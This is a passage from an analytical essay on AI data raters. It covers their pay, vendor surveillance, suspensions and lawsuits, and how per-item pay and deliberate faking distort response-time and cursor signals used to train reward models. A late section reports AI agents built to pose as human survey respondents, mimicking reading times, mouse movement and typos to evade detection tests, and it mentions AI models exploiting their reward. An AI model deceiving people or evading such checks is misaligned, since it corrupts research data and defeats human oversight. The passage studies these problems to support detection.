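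More demanding work doesn't always bring better pay. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes an investigation of Mindrift, a company that recruits Africans as "AI tutors". Some have graduate degrees in subjects from physics to comparative literature. Joan Kinyua, a workers' advocate in the story, said that even someone with a PhD earns the same as every other annotator.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that Outlier bases wages on what is customary in each country, so pay for similar tasks differs greatly. But some contractors in rich countries also earn little once unpaid hours are included. By their own estimates, a Portuguese contractor for Outlier earned about $4 an hour, an American less than $5 and a German $7. A British student reported doing 36 hours of paid work in three months, starting at $15 an hour, and 12 hours of unpaid training. That comes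 to $11.25 an hour at the starting rate, below the British minimum wage.

AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in lower-income countries, who spent 22.7 hours a week on the platform and were unpaid for 7.8 of them, about a third. AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that American data workers face conditions similar to those in the Global South. The comparison is fair for unpaid waiting, training and sudden loss of work, but it overstates the similarity in wages. $15 an hour is more than seven times what the Kenyan contractors got, and the gap is still considerable after adjusting for differences in prices.

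### What vendors record

The simplest monitoring is a timer. Outlier uses an on-screen one from Hubstaff, which makes software for supervising remote workers. Raters pause it when they go to the toilet, so they aren't paid for the break. Scale AI also takes the screenshots mentioned in the first section, and other companies track mouse movement or keystrokes.

The most detailed allegations concern Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI. On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and that the site records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris,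 found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company, Persona, and noyb alleges that the site repeats these checks without explanation.

If DiPLab is right, Scale AI already holds data close to what the methods in the previous section need. Chang and colleagues recorded the cursor about ten times a second. A reading every few seconds would be much coarser, but it could still show roughly how long a rater spent on each answer and how far down they scrolled.

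Some of the trackers belong to advertisers. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports noyb's allegation that pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while freelancers were training AI. A pixel is code that notifies another company of a page visit. Independent data in *outlier.ai*, from the privacy company Ghostery, is consistent with part of this allegation. Ghostery detected Facebook's tracker on about 62% of the Outlier pages it observed, TikTok's on 59%, and FullStory, an analytics tool that can replay visits, on 68%. These figures cover the whole outlier.ai domain, so they may mix pages where people work with pages that advertise the job.

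Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. It said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, Popular AI reported in early November. No regulator had found any wrongdoing by then. The later sections on consent and law cover whether such agreement is enough.

Raters may not be able to find out where the data collected about them goes. Researchers at Northeastern University studied nine companies that make workplace monitoring software and found that platforms passed workers' email addresses to as many as six outside companies, usually without disclosing which ones.

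Vendors also have a new reason to record their workers. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ explains that AI companies have already used most of the public internet's text and are looking for recordings of people at work to train on. Vendors that once logged mouse movements only to catch idle workers may now be able to sell those logs.

Monitoring of this kind can be avoided. In 2024, Accenture staff who handle Google's help pages won a union contract that bans software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements. They are writers and don't rate chatbots, but they also work remotely for a vendor on Google's products.

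### Suspensions and lawsuits

Raters usually lose access to work when an automated system flags them. In the union's survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker logged in to find their account suspended for "violating community guidelines", and support sent what looked like a template reply. Three months later, a manager who knew the worker got the suspension lifted, which led the worker to think that software had imposed it for no good reason. Another Outlier worker, in India, told AlgorithmWatch that the company suspended their account for an unspecified policy breach and never paid them the $20 to $30 they had earned comparing pairs of answers.

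Complaining about conditions can also be risky. In January 2025 Ricardo Levario, one of the first GlobalLogic super raters, helped send about 1,800 colleagues a questionnaire on pay and working conditions. Two weeks later the company banned workers from using its social channels during working hours. Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi, and was fired a few hours after the head of human resources replied to it. He and a colleague who was also fired took their cases to the labour board, which then had too few members to function.

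AlgorithmWatch describes three lawsuits against Scale AI in California. In the first, from October 2024, the plaintiffs accuse it and two other companies of dismissing more than 500 workers without the legally required 60 days' notice. In December 2024, Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued for unpaid wages, saying the company had promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it. A third suit, filed in January 2025, concerns overtime and rest breaks. The privacy company DeleteMe reports that plaintiffs in a class action accuse Scale AI of monitoring their browser history and mouse movements. Outlier's terms may make such cases harder for its American users to bring in future, since they require private arbitration of disputes and rule out class actions.

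Scale AI disputes these allegations. A spokesperson quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) said the company complies with US labour law and tries to pay a living wage by local standards. The company also says it makes almost all payments on time and resolves more than 90% of payment queries within three days.

### Why people take the work, and why vendors watch them

Many workers in the union's survey wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home at hours they chose. This flexibility matters a great deal to people who would struggle to hold an ordinary job. In the survey, 34% reported a disability, and others were looking after children. One had moved to online work after catching COVID three times at an on-site job. Another said the job "could be perfect" if her employer fixed a few things. A contractor described the difficulties of platform work to the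 migration researcher Mira Wallis, but added that she knew she was free.

Some rating pays very well. AI companies increasingly want specialists to write and grade answers in their own fields, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour. Few raters earn close to that. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. Specialists are not necessarily secure, however. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds many laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates among the better-paid workers.

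Vendors have some good reasons to monitor raters. A vendor that pays by the hour for work done in thousands of homes needs some evidence of who did the work and that they worked the hours. AlgorithmWatch found a black market in accounts for Outlier and similar sites, which people in poorer countries use to try to get European wages. If a vendor has promised its client native German speakers, it has good reason to check that the person working is the one it hired. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, says platforms justify their silence about suspensions as a way to keep scammers from learning the rules. She objects that this punishes honest workers too.

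These reasons justify a timer and an identity check, and perhaps occasional screenshots, but not sending data from a rater's browser to TikTok. Time limits have a different purpose, presumably to let the vendor quote its client a price and keep to it. The vendor could do that with an estimate instead of a limit, so that raters wouldn't lose money whenever a task turns out to be hard.

### Needing the money and not knowing what counts

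Raters know that their employers measure them, but often don't know how. Only 14% of those surveyed said that the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 36% called them very unclear. One Digitive worker asked what the company was collecting and why, and said that "no one gave me straight answers". Raters who don't know how they are measured can't tell whether their employer will take a long pause as care or idleness.

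Many raters can't afford to experiment. For 45%, the data job was their only one. A quarter relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid (the health programme for people on low incomes). Housing costs had made 22% homeless at some time.

The 凤凰网 article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a woman it calls Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI. Mercor, which supplies specialists to AI developers, offered her a job on condition that she install monitoring software, and she signed at once. Nobody told her whose AI she was training, but she liked the work, and the pay was good. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.

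Katya's next offer from Mercor arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory call was 45 minutes after she signed. The job was to rate a chatbot's conversations with users, including how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was right. She was afraid that this project would disappear too, so she kept rating until she had to sleep. Any response times recorded that night would reflect her tiredness as well as her opinion of the chatbot.

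## How pay per item changes what a response time means

Suppose the rater with the stained rug had clicked A after 8 seconds instead of 41. The methods described so far would treat this as a sign of a strong preference, and it might be one. If B opened by recommending bleach, which ruins wool, the rater could reject it without reading on. But the rater might have been in a hurry and followed a hunch, or skimmed both answers and picked the shorter one. The choice might also have been easy but not very important to the rater. If two one-line answers differed only in that one misspelled "vinegar", most people would pick the other at once and hardly care.

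A rough formula separates these cases:

response time = words read / reading speed + decision time,

where the decision time averages (b/v) tanh(bv), as in the drift-diffusion model. A short total can come from a large v, a small b or few words read. Even a large v can mislead, because it is relative to the noise in the rater's judgement, so an obvious spelling mistake makes v large although little is at stake.

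When answers are long, raters spend most of their time reading. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), a study that set crowdworkers' pay by the length of the text, assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute on a computer screen. At that speed, two 300-word answers take 144 seconds to read, and a rater who reads 10% faster finishes 13 seconds sooner. A strong preference that speeds up the decision by a second or two would be hard to detect among such differences. The original 41 seconds were only long enough to read about 170 words at that speed, so the rater with the rug had probably skipped much of answer B.

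### Why pay per item lowers the decision boundary

Take a rater for whom v = 1 on every pair, and who needs 1 unit of time per task for everything except the decision, such as reading and loading the next page. If the employer pays 1 for every finished item, the rater's earnings per unit of time are

1 / (mean decision time + 1) = 1 / (b tanh(b) + 1).

Waiting for more evidence only makes the denominator larger. The best-paid choice is b = 0, which means clicking at random.

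Few employers would put up with that for long. Suppose they could check every answer and paid only when the rater picked the better one. Earnings would then shrink in proportion to the chance of being right, 1 / (1 + exp(−2b)):

| Boundary b | Better answer chosen | Mean decision time | Earnings if every item earns pay | Earnings if only correct items do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
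| 0.25 | 62% | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 | 69% | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Even with perfect checking, the b that pays best is only about 0.4, and a rater who adopts it gets 31% of the pairs wrong. A careful rater with b = 1 earns exactly as much as one who clicks at random. To make b = 1 the best-paid choice, the employer would have to deduct about 1.3 items' pay for every mistake. Preferences can't be checked this way, since only the rater knows which answer they prefer. A developer can compare the rater's picks with other people's, but a mismatch may be a difference of taste.

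Suppose the answers are longer, so reading takes 10 units of time instead of 1. If only correct items earn pay, the best b rises to about 1.45, because a mistake now wastes a lot of reading time. If every item earns pay, the best b is still 0, but going from b = 1 to b = 0 raises earnings by less than 8%, whereas keeping b = 1 and halving the reading time raises them by 87%.

Raters who judge long answers therefore have more reason to skim than to decide hastily. Skimming is worse for a developer because it changes what the rater knows about the answers. b doesn't capture that change, since a rater who reads only the opening lines may still weigh them with great care.

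Real people are less calculating than the formula assumes. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites an older experiment by Horton and Chilton in which crowdworkers responded to how much a task paid but not to how long it took. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, customers can also reject work, which costs the worker the pay and lowers an approval rating that many customers check before accepting someone. Rejection therefore works somewhat like the deduction for mistakes. The formula gives the direction in which pay per item pushes people, but experiments are needed to measure how far they go.

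### How a rushed click gains influence

A rusher with v = 1 and b = 0.5 picks the better answer 73% of the time, for a mean choice of 0.46, and takes 0.23 units of time on average. An analyst who assumes that b = 1 and divides the mean choice by the mean time gets 2, twice the true strength. An analyst who makes the same assumption but uses only the choices gets 0.5, half the true strength, because a careful rater with a preference of 0.5 would also pick the better answer 73% of the time.

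This matters once raters disagree. Suppose a careful rater (v = +1, b = 1) prefers A, a rusher (v = −1, b = 0.5) prefers B just as strongly, and both judge a great many such pairs. The true average is 0. The analyst's answer depends on the method:

| How the analyst estimates v | Careful rater (truly +1) | Rusher (truly −1) | Average (truly 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone, assuming b = 1 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
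| Mean choice divided by mean time, assuming b = 1 | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Weighting each choice by its time, assuming b = 1 | +1 | −3.1 | −1.1 |
| Weighting each choice by its time, with one estimated b for both | +0.12 | −1 | −0.44 |
| Either use of time, with each rater's own b | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows use the steep weights of Echenique and colleagues, whose method has to estimate the boundary. In an appendix, they prove that if raters' boundaries differ, then with enough data the estimate falls to the lowest boundary in the crowd, which belongs to the most hurried rater. In the example, that gives the right value for the rusher, but the careful rater's slower choices get hardly any weight and a preference of +1 shrinks to +0.12, so the average still favours the rusher. Echenique and colleagues conclude that unobserved differences between boundaries are "not harmless", though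 the error stays small if the boundaries are close together.

The extra influence does not come from extra information. In Li and colleagues' *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, how much a judgement can contribute to the estimate depends on the average decision time. By that measure, a rushed judgement in this example can contribute about 30% as much as a careful one (0.23 against 0.76).

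Which raters have the lowest boundary depends partly on money. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) point out that crowdworkers who live mainly on these earnings need a minimum hourly income, so time matters more to them than to someone earning a little extra. If they hurry as a result, a method that treats speed as strength of feeling gives the most weight to the people under the most pressure, who have reflected less than the others.

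Leaving response times out also distorts the result, because an estimate from clicks alone halves the strength of the rusher's preference. One could defend the extra weight as rough compensation for people whose preferences the usual method underestimates. I doubt many of them would want it in this form, because 27% of the rusher's clicks go to the answer they like less, and the weighting amplifies those clicks too. If hurried raters also tend to use the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer or the one on the left, the model learns that shortcut especially strongly.

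### What experiments on pay have found

The most direct comparison of pay per item with pay for time is more than a decade old. For *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) asked Mechanical Turk workers to look for planets in graphs of stars' brightness, where a planet passing in front of its star shows up as a small dip. The researchers had planted dips in some of the graphs, so they knew the right answers. They assigned 356 workers at random to one of three pay schemes, after a pilot study had helped them set rates that came to similar hourly earnings:

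| | 3.31 cents per graph | 8 cents per minute | 1.97 cents per dip marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly earnings | $5.58 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| Seconds per graph | 21 | 35 | 28 |
| Share of marks that were correct | 66.0% | 71.3% | 63.5% |
| Share of planted dips found | 45.4% | 49.7% | 48.5% |

Workers paid per minute took 62% longer over each graph than those paid per graph, and did somewhat better. The per-graph workers did especially badly at finding the faintest dips. They might have gone even faster if the website hadn't made everyone spend at least five seconds on each graph. Because workers were assigned to pay schemes at random, the difference in time was caused by the scheme. An analyst who pooled the three groups and took speed as a sign of conviction would have mistaken this effect of pay for greater conviction among the per-graph workers.

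Paying by the minute also distorted response times. Workers paid this way were inactive for about 15% of their session, compared with 10% for those paid per graph, so some of their long response times were probably due to breaks.

A much larger recent experiment found a smaller effect. For *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2025) recruited 3,030 workers on Prolific, another crowdwork platform, to type out handwritten sentences for five minutes. Most of them could choose between 3 cents per correct sentence and an hourly wage, set at random between $1.20 and $21. The random offers made it possible to separate the effect of hourly pay from differences in who chooses it. Hourly pay reduced output by 6.4%. Output included every finished sentence, even those with mistakes, so the result is mainly about speed. People also have less room to hurry when typing than when judging, because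 they can't type much faster than they already do, but they can always stop looking sooner.

Herbst also found that people who turned down a good hourly wage for piece rates were more productive than those who took it. A vendor that let its raters choose how to be paid would therefore see faster work from those on piece rates even if the scheme changed nobody's behaviour.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a pessimistic view of crowdworkers' effort. In the study, 2,784 Prolific workers each checked ten tables of greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. They earned a flat £1.95, which rewards speed just as pay per item does. Half were also told that the most accurate 10% would get another £0.75, but the offer made no difference to accuracy. The researchers suspect that most workers were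 already doing their best, and note that many spent longer on the tables than expected. They also say the bonus may have been too small or seemed too hard to win.

The researchers could learn little about the quality of the work from response times. Workers' total time hardly correlated with their accuracy (r below 0.04), and they spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong. But in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, slower workers were more accurate. Some people may be slow because they are careful and others because they are struggling, which would explain both results but make a single response time hard to interpret.

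Beck and colleagues also required some workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and these workers rejected fewer figures. When disagreeing takes more effort for the same pay, workers' stated judgements change as well as their response times, and no analysis of timing will reveal that change.

Other attempts to buy better work with bonuses have had mixed results. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk that tested when bonuses for good work help. Hettiachchi and colleagues take its lesson to be that money improves quality in tasks where more time or effort can improve the result. Their own task seemed to be of that kind. Workers drew boxes around faces in photographs containing up to 14, and became less accurate as the number of faces rose. Yet neither bonuses nor matching pay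 to the effort an image required improved the work. Of the five methods the researchers first tried, only test questions with immediate feedback did, and a refined version raised accuracy by about 7%. Preferences have no correct answers to check against, so chatbot raters can't get the same kind of feedback on most of their work.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews research suggesting that tight deadlines make annotators fall back on superficial judgements, which can raise agreement between them for the wrong reasons. This is a problem for agreement among several raters, the most successful signal in the ResponseRank experiments. If four hurried people all pick the longer answer, their agreement looks like a strong preference.

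The evidence on time limits is less one-sided than James's summary. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim and Huang (2024) limited how long crowdworkers could view each image before classifying it. The effect on performance shrank as the limit increased, and combining several workers' answers preserved data quality and helped identify the images that needed more time. Lim and Huang report that workers preferred the shorter limits, although James cites the study as evidence that strict limits reduce satisfaction.

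None of these experiments had people compare chatbot answers. Together they make it likely that pay per item shortens response times, by a few per cent to more than a third, depending on how easily a worker can cut corners. The reduction is probably towards the upper end of that range for long answers, because they are easy to skim.

### What statistics can repair

If everyone rushes equally, the bias can in principle be corrected. With b = 0.5 for all raters, the method of Echenique and colleagues would estimate that boundary and recover the true average. An analyst who wrongly assumed b = 1 and divided choices by times would double every estimated preference but leave the ranking of the answers unchanged. The developer would still need about three times as many judgements for the same precision. But some raters hurry more than others, and the same rater hurries more at some times than at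 others, which is harder to correct.

ResponseRank compares response times only within one rater's work. This removes lasting differences between people, whether they come from temperament, reading speed or pay. But it also prevents comparing how much different people care, which is what Echenique and colleagues most wanted to do.

Response times are also harder to interpret when a rater becomes less careful during a session. Suppose someone starts the evening with b = 1 and is down to 0.5 by the end. For a pair with v = 1, their mean decision time falls from 0.76 to 0.23, which is less than a careful rater needs when v = 4. The pairs they judged when most tired would appear to be the ones they felt most strongly about. James notes that long sessions without breaks cause fatigue and make responses more variable. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the average time per table fell from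 71 seconds on the first three to 48 on the rest, within a single short task. Everyone saw the same three tables first, so part of the drop may be due to the tables. Comparing only pairs that a rater judged close together would reduce the effect of a slow decline, but it would leave fewer comparisons. It also wouldn't correct for a rater who rushes one pair to make up for time lost on the previous one.

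Another remedy is to estimate a boundary for each rater. If someone judges equally difficult pairs many times, with mean choice m and mean decision time t, then

b² = t · artanh(m) / m.

For the rusher this gives 0.23 × 0.5 / 0.46 = 0.25, so b = 0.5, as it should be. In practice, raters don't want to answer the same question a hundred times, so the developer would have to fit the boundaries together with the reward model, using a long record of each person's work. Echenique and colleagues say this can't be done with only one judgement from each anonymous rater.

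As a compromise for such cases, they propose grouping the data by something the developer can observe, such as the type of task, the interface or the pool of raters, and estimating one boundary per group. The pay scheme and the time limit would be obvious additions, and vendors already know both. But raters on the same contract don't all need the money equally, so within each group the estimate again moves towards the most hurried rater. Because it depends on the very fastest responses, a few accidental clicks might be enough to lower it.

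Reading time needs a separate correction. The simplest is to predict it from the number of words and subtract it from the response time, but this works only for people who read everything. If the two rug answers came to 470 words, the predicted reading time would be 113 seconds, and the rater who clicked after 41 seconds would have a decision time of minus 72 seconds. The developer could discard such responses as too fast to be genuine, but that would also remove the rater who stopped at the word "bleach", whose preference was strong and well founded.

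Scrolling records would give a better idea of how much of each answer the rater saw. Alternatively, the web page could hide the buttons until the rater says they have finished reading, and start timing then. But people form opinions as they read, so a rater who had already decided would click immediately, even if their preference was mild.

### Changing the contract

Hourly pay removes the reward for finishing each item sooner, but employers can bring it back by other means. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that vendors who pay by the hour may still run their workforce like a call centre, with quotas. In the example above, a quota of 0.8 items per unit of time leaves 0.25 units for each decision, which forces b down to about 0.52 whatever the wage. Most American data workers in the union survey had to meet average estimated times, which could have the same effect.

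Between March 2020 and April 2021, Scale AI's subsidiary Remotasks ran a scheme in Venezuela that was closer to ordinary employment, with training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. *How do platforms pay data workers*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, analyses the company's records of hours, quality and payments. The scheme attracted many people, some of whom made it their main source of income. But the company capped paid hours, and its criteria for bonuses and sanctions were unclear. Workers paid by the hour may still hurry if they don't know what would lose them their bonus.

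A vendor that prefers to pay per item can at least adjust the price to the length of the text. The study that assumed 250 words a minute paid 5 cents plus 17 cents for each estimated minute of reading. This keeps long answers from paying poorly for the time they take, though someone who skims in half the estimated time still earns nearly twice as much per hour. James recommends fair hourly rates based on observed completion times, more money for harder items and no excessive time caps. The advice is sound, but if completion times were observed under a harsh deadline, the new rate would assume the same rushed pace.

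Deadlines can also reverse the meaning of a long response time. A rater who is still undecided near the limit has to guess, so the slowest answers may be among the least considered. Removing the limit solves this, but raters paid per item still have an incentive to rush. Lim and Huang argue that limits make a flat price fairer because nobody can end up working far longer than the price allows for. That seems reasonable for images that people recognise at a glance, but a limit short enough to keep the wage predictable may be too short for reading a page of text.

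Unhurried judgements cost more. At the rates Mao and colleagues paid, a graph cost 4.6 cents under pay by the minute, about 40% more than the 3.3 cents it cost under pay per graph, for a modest gain in accuracy. A developer who only wants clicks could reasonably buy more hurried judgements instead, because random mistakes average out. But buying more judgements does not remove the bias that rushing puts into response times. A developer who wants response times to measure preferences therefore has to pay for unhurried judgements, even though the times themselves may be free to record.

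## How raters can game a measure of their behaviour

Paying for unhurried judgements removes one reason for misleading traces, but raters may still have another if they know, or think they know, what the developer is measuring. Gaming means changing a measured behaviour to improve one's score or pay without changing what the measure should track. Suppose a vendor paid a bonus for reading answers in full, and judged this by how far down the rater scrolled. The rater with the stained rug could scroll to the bottom of answer B without reading it, wait a few seconds and click A, and the log would look the same as if they had read B in full.

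A rater who is gaming the log would stop if the recording stopped. Errors, such as clicking B by accident, and rushing can also spoil the log, but they aren't gaming. A rater who skims because the pay per item is low would skim just as fast if nobody recorded the scrolling.

Self-protection against an unfair measure is harder to classify. In the job Salomons describes, software treated a still mouse as a sign of idleness. Suppose a worker there nudged the mouse every few seconds while reading a long passage. The nudging responds to the measure, but it makes the score more accurate because the worker is working. If the vendor later sold the same cursor log as evidence of what the worker liked, the nudges would be false data, though the worker never meant to mislead anyone about their preferences.

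### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now has a more general form, which is that a measure stops measuring well when people use it as a target. The law also applies to AI models that exploit their reward, which a later section covers.

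Chang and colleagues' classifier relies on people's tendency to read further down an answer they like. This holds as long as people scroll mainly out of interest. If scrolling also earned money, some people would scroll for the money, and their scrolling would look the same in the log as that of interested readers.

People will deliberately alter an implicit signal even when no wage is at stake. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment with a custom-built music player. Participants who were told that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. The researchers also found strategic changes in listening time. However, listeners have a reason to care about what the player recommends to them next, whereas raters seldom have a comparable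 interest in what a chatbot will tell strangers.

### How hard each signal is to fake

Implicit behaviour can be easier to fake than it seems, because people can often control what they normally do without thinking. For example, breathing is automatic, but anyone can hold their breath for a few seconds.

| Signal | Control | A simple fake | Cost to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time and cursor position | Full | Nudge the mouse, or use a device that does | Almost none |
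| Scrolling | Full | Scroll to the end | A second or two |
| A short response time | Full | Click sooner | Negative, since it saves time |
| A long response time | Full | Wait, or work in another tab | Lost earnings under pay per item |
| Gaze | Mostly automatic, but easy to direct | Stare at a paragraph without taking it in | Tiring over a whole shift |
| Facial expression | Partial | Smile or frown on purpose | Tiring, and often unconvincing |
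| Brain signals | Little | Clench the jaw or think of something else | Easy to spoil, hard to steer |

Response time is the cheapest signal developers could collect, but raters can benefit from faking a short one. A rater who knew that Echenique and colleagues give more weight to fast choices could gain influence by deciding on a rule in advance, such as "always pick the shorter answer", and clicking at once.

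Pretending to be slow costs more. A rater who could otherwise earn $15 an hour gives up about $8 by adding ten seconds to each of 200 items.

Cursor movements in Chang and colleagues' study were less unreflective than the phrase "implicit feedback" suggests. The instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to where they were looking. This was a sensible way to get cleaner data, but it means the study's most successful training signal was partly something workers did on request. It also leaves open how well cursor movements would predict preferences without that encouragement.

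Gaze and facial expressions take more effort to fake, but a rater only has to fool the equipment in use. A webcam that roughly estimates where someone is looking can't distinguish reading from staring. A rater could easily ruin a recording of brain signals but would struggle to fake a particular preference. Ruined recordings are a smaller problem for the developer because they add noise without pushing the model in a chosen direction.

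### A simple model of faking

Let the recorded signal be the sum of true interest and faked activity:

S = I + F.

Suppose true interest I has variance 1, and faking F varies independently of it from rater to rater, with variance 3. The variance of S is then 4, and its correlation with true interest is

1 / √(1 + 3) = 0.5.

At a correlation of 0.5, true interest accounts for a quarter of the variation in the signal. The correlation would be 1 without faking, 0.71 if the faking had a variance of 1, and 0.33 if it had a variance of 8.

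A developer could make up for independent faking by collecting more data. With variance 3, it takes four times as many raters to estimate average interest as precisely as before. But more data won't help if faking depends on the content. Raters who want to look thorough have to scroll more when an answer is long, so a model trained on scrolling could favour long answers however many raters there were.

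Faking does less harm if everyone does it equally. Suppose five raters would naturally spend 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds on a task, depending on how much it interests them. If each adds 30 seconds, the times become 50, 70, 90, 110 and 130, and their correlation with the natural times is still 1. Similarly, a rater who adds the same delay to every item doesn't affect ResponseRank, because the order of that rater's times stays the same.

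The amounts of time raters add have to be equal, though, not their total times. If the vendor announces a minimum of 90 seconds and everyone waits just long enough to meet it, the times become 90, 90, 90, 90 and 100. The most interested rater still stands out, but the other four look identical.

Faking can also spread if a vendor ranks its raters by S, because honest raters fall behind the fakers and may start faking to keep their jobs. If everyone ended up faking by the same amount, the signal would recover, but everyone would be wasting time on faking.

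### How workers pass existing checks

Employees already fake activity to fool trackers. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo disclosed that it had dismissed more than a dozen people after investigating simulated keyboard activity. Minimum-time rules are even easier to satisfy, because a worker can leave the page open.

Some people share or sell ways to get around the screening of crowdworkers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the psychologist Leib Litman found social networks where people exchange tips on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English.

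Language models then let people produce fluent answers without doing the work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites an early estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise a text. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 participants about their attitudes to drones. They looked for language-model use mainly by checking for copying and pasting, and suspected it in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

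The researchers had told participants that they would record typing, clicks and mouse movements. On Mechanical Turk, this evidently didn't deter many people from using AI. Disabling copy and paste there reduced suspected use but also lowered the quality of the answers. On Prolific, the researchers simply asked participants not to use AI and then found no suspected use. Such requests may not be reliable, since *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a crowdwork task in which up to 24% of participants used language models despite being asked not to.

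Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a language model, and pasting is an ambiguous clue. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but some of them may have been moving their own words around.

### AI agents that pose as people

An AI agent can now fill in a whole survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which test whether a respondent is following instructions. It also matched its simulated reading times to the education level of its assigned persona, moved the mouse in a humanlike way, and typed one key at a time, making and correcting typos. Researchers want to use reading time and mouse movement, among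 other traces, as evidence of preference.

How many respondents actually use such agents is in dispute. Three recent studies counted different things:

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspected language-model help with at least one open answer | Over 80% | Under 10% on Prolific |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for AI | 41% | 6 to 20% on six platforms |
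| Gordon and colleagues | Text that a person probably didn't write | About 16% | Under 1% across 12 companies |

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes the study by Andrew Gordon's team. Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, employs Gordon and paid for the work. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific has not let them use its detection tool. Gordon thinks even the flagged responses came mostly from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they were much worse than current chatbots' answers.

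Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, had a better standard of comparison. They gave the same tests to 211 people in person, of whom 2.4% failed. The most effective was a typing test that flagged responses with an unusually fast or even rhythm, too few keystrokes, or pasting that didn't look human. None of the 211 people failed it, while all three commercial agents failed it every time when given simple instructions.

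The researchers also invited experts to build agents that could escape detection. Six experts who hadn't seen the survey failed completely. A seventh, who knew all five tests and could practise on them, built an agent that they never caught, although it did not try to evade one of them, an automated check by Google. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. That is too expensive for filling in surveys but would be cheap for a specialist rater earning $400 an hour, and the cost will probably fall.

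*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) similarly found that text-only detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent, but that the agents still left distinctive behavioural traces. Targeted instructions could hide any one of these traces, but a combination of traces identified the agents considerably better than the best text detector.

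Behavioural traces currently help catch people who fake their answers, partly because most fakers haven't needed to fake the traces as well. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests and keep inventing new ones, so that nobody can prepare for them. That advice conflicts with telling raters what the developer measures, a problem discussed in the next section.

### Whether raters have gamed a reward model's signals

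There is no known case of raters gaming an implicit signal that a developer used to train a reward model. The risk is an inference from the music experiment, the activity trackers and the surveys.

The lack of cases isn't very reassuring, because raters have had few opportunities to game these signals. Only a handful of research projects have trained on them, and developers have seldom tied them to pay. Chang and colleagues' workers could claim their payment once they had completed a task, so they would have gained nothing by lingering over an answer to pretend they liked it. They came from Mechanical Turk, which has the worst record in the table above, but the entry requirements, including a working webcam, would have kept out most AI agents.

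### Bonuses and golden questions

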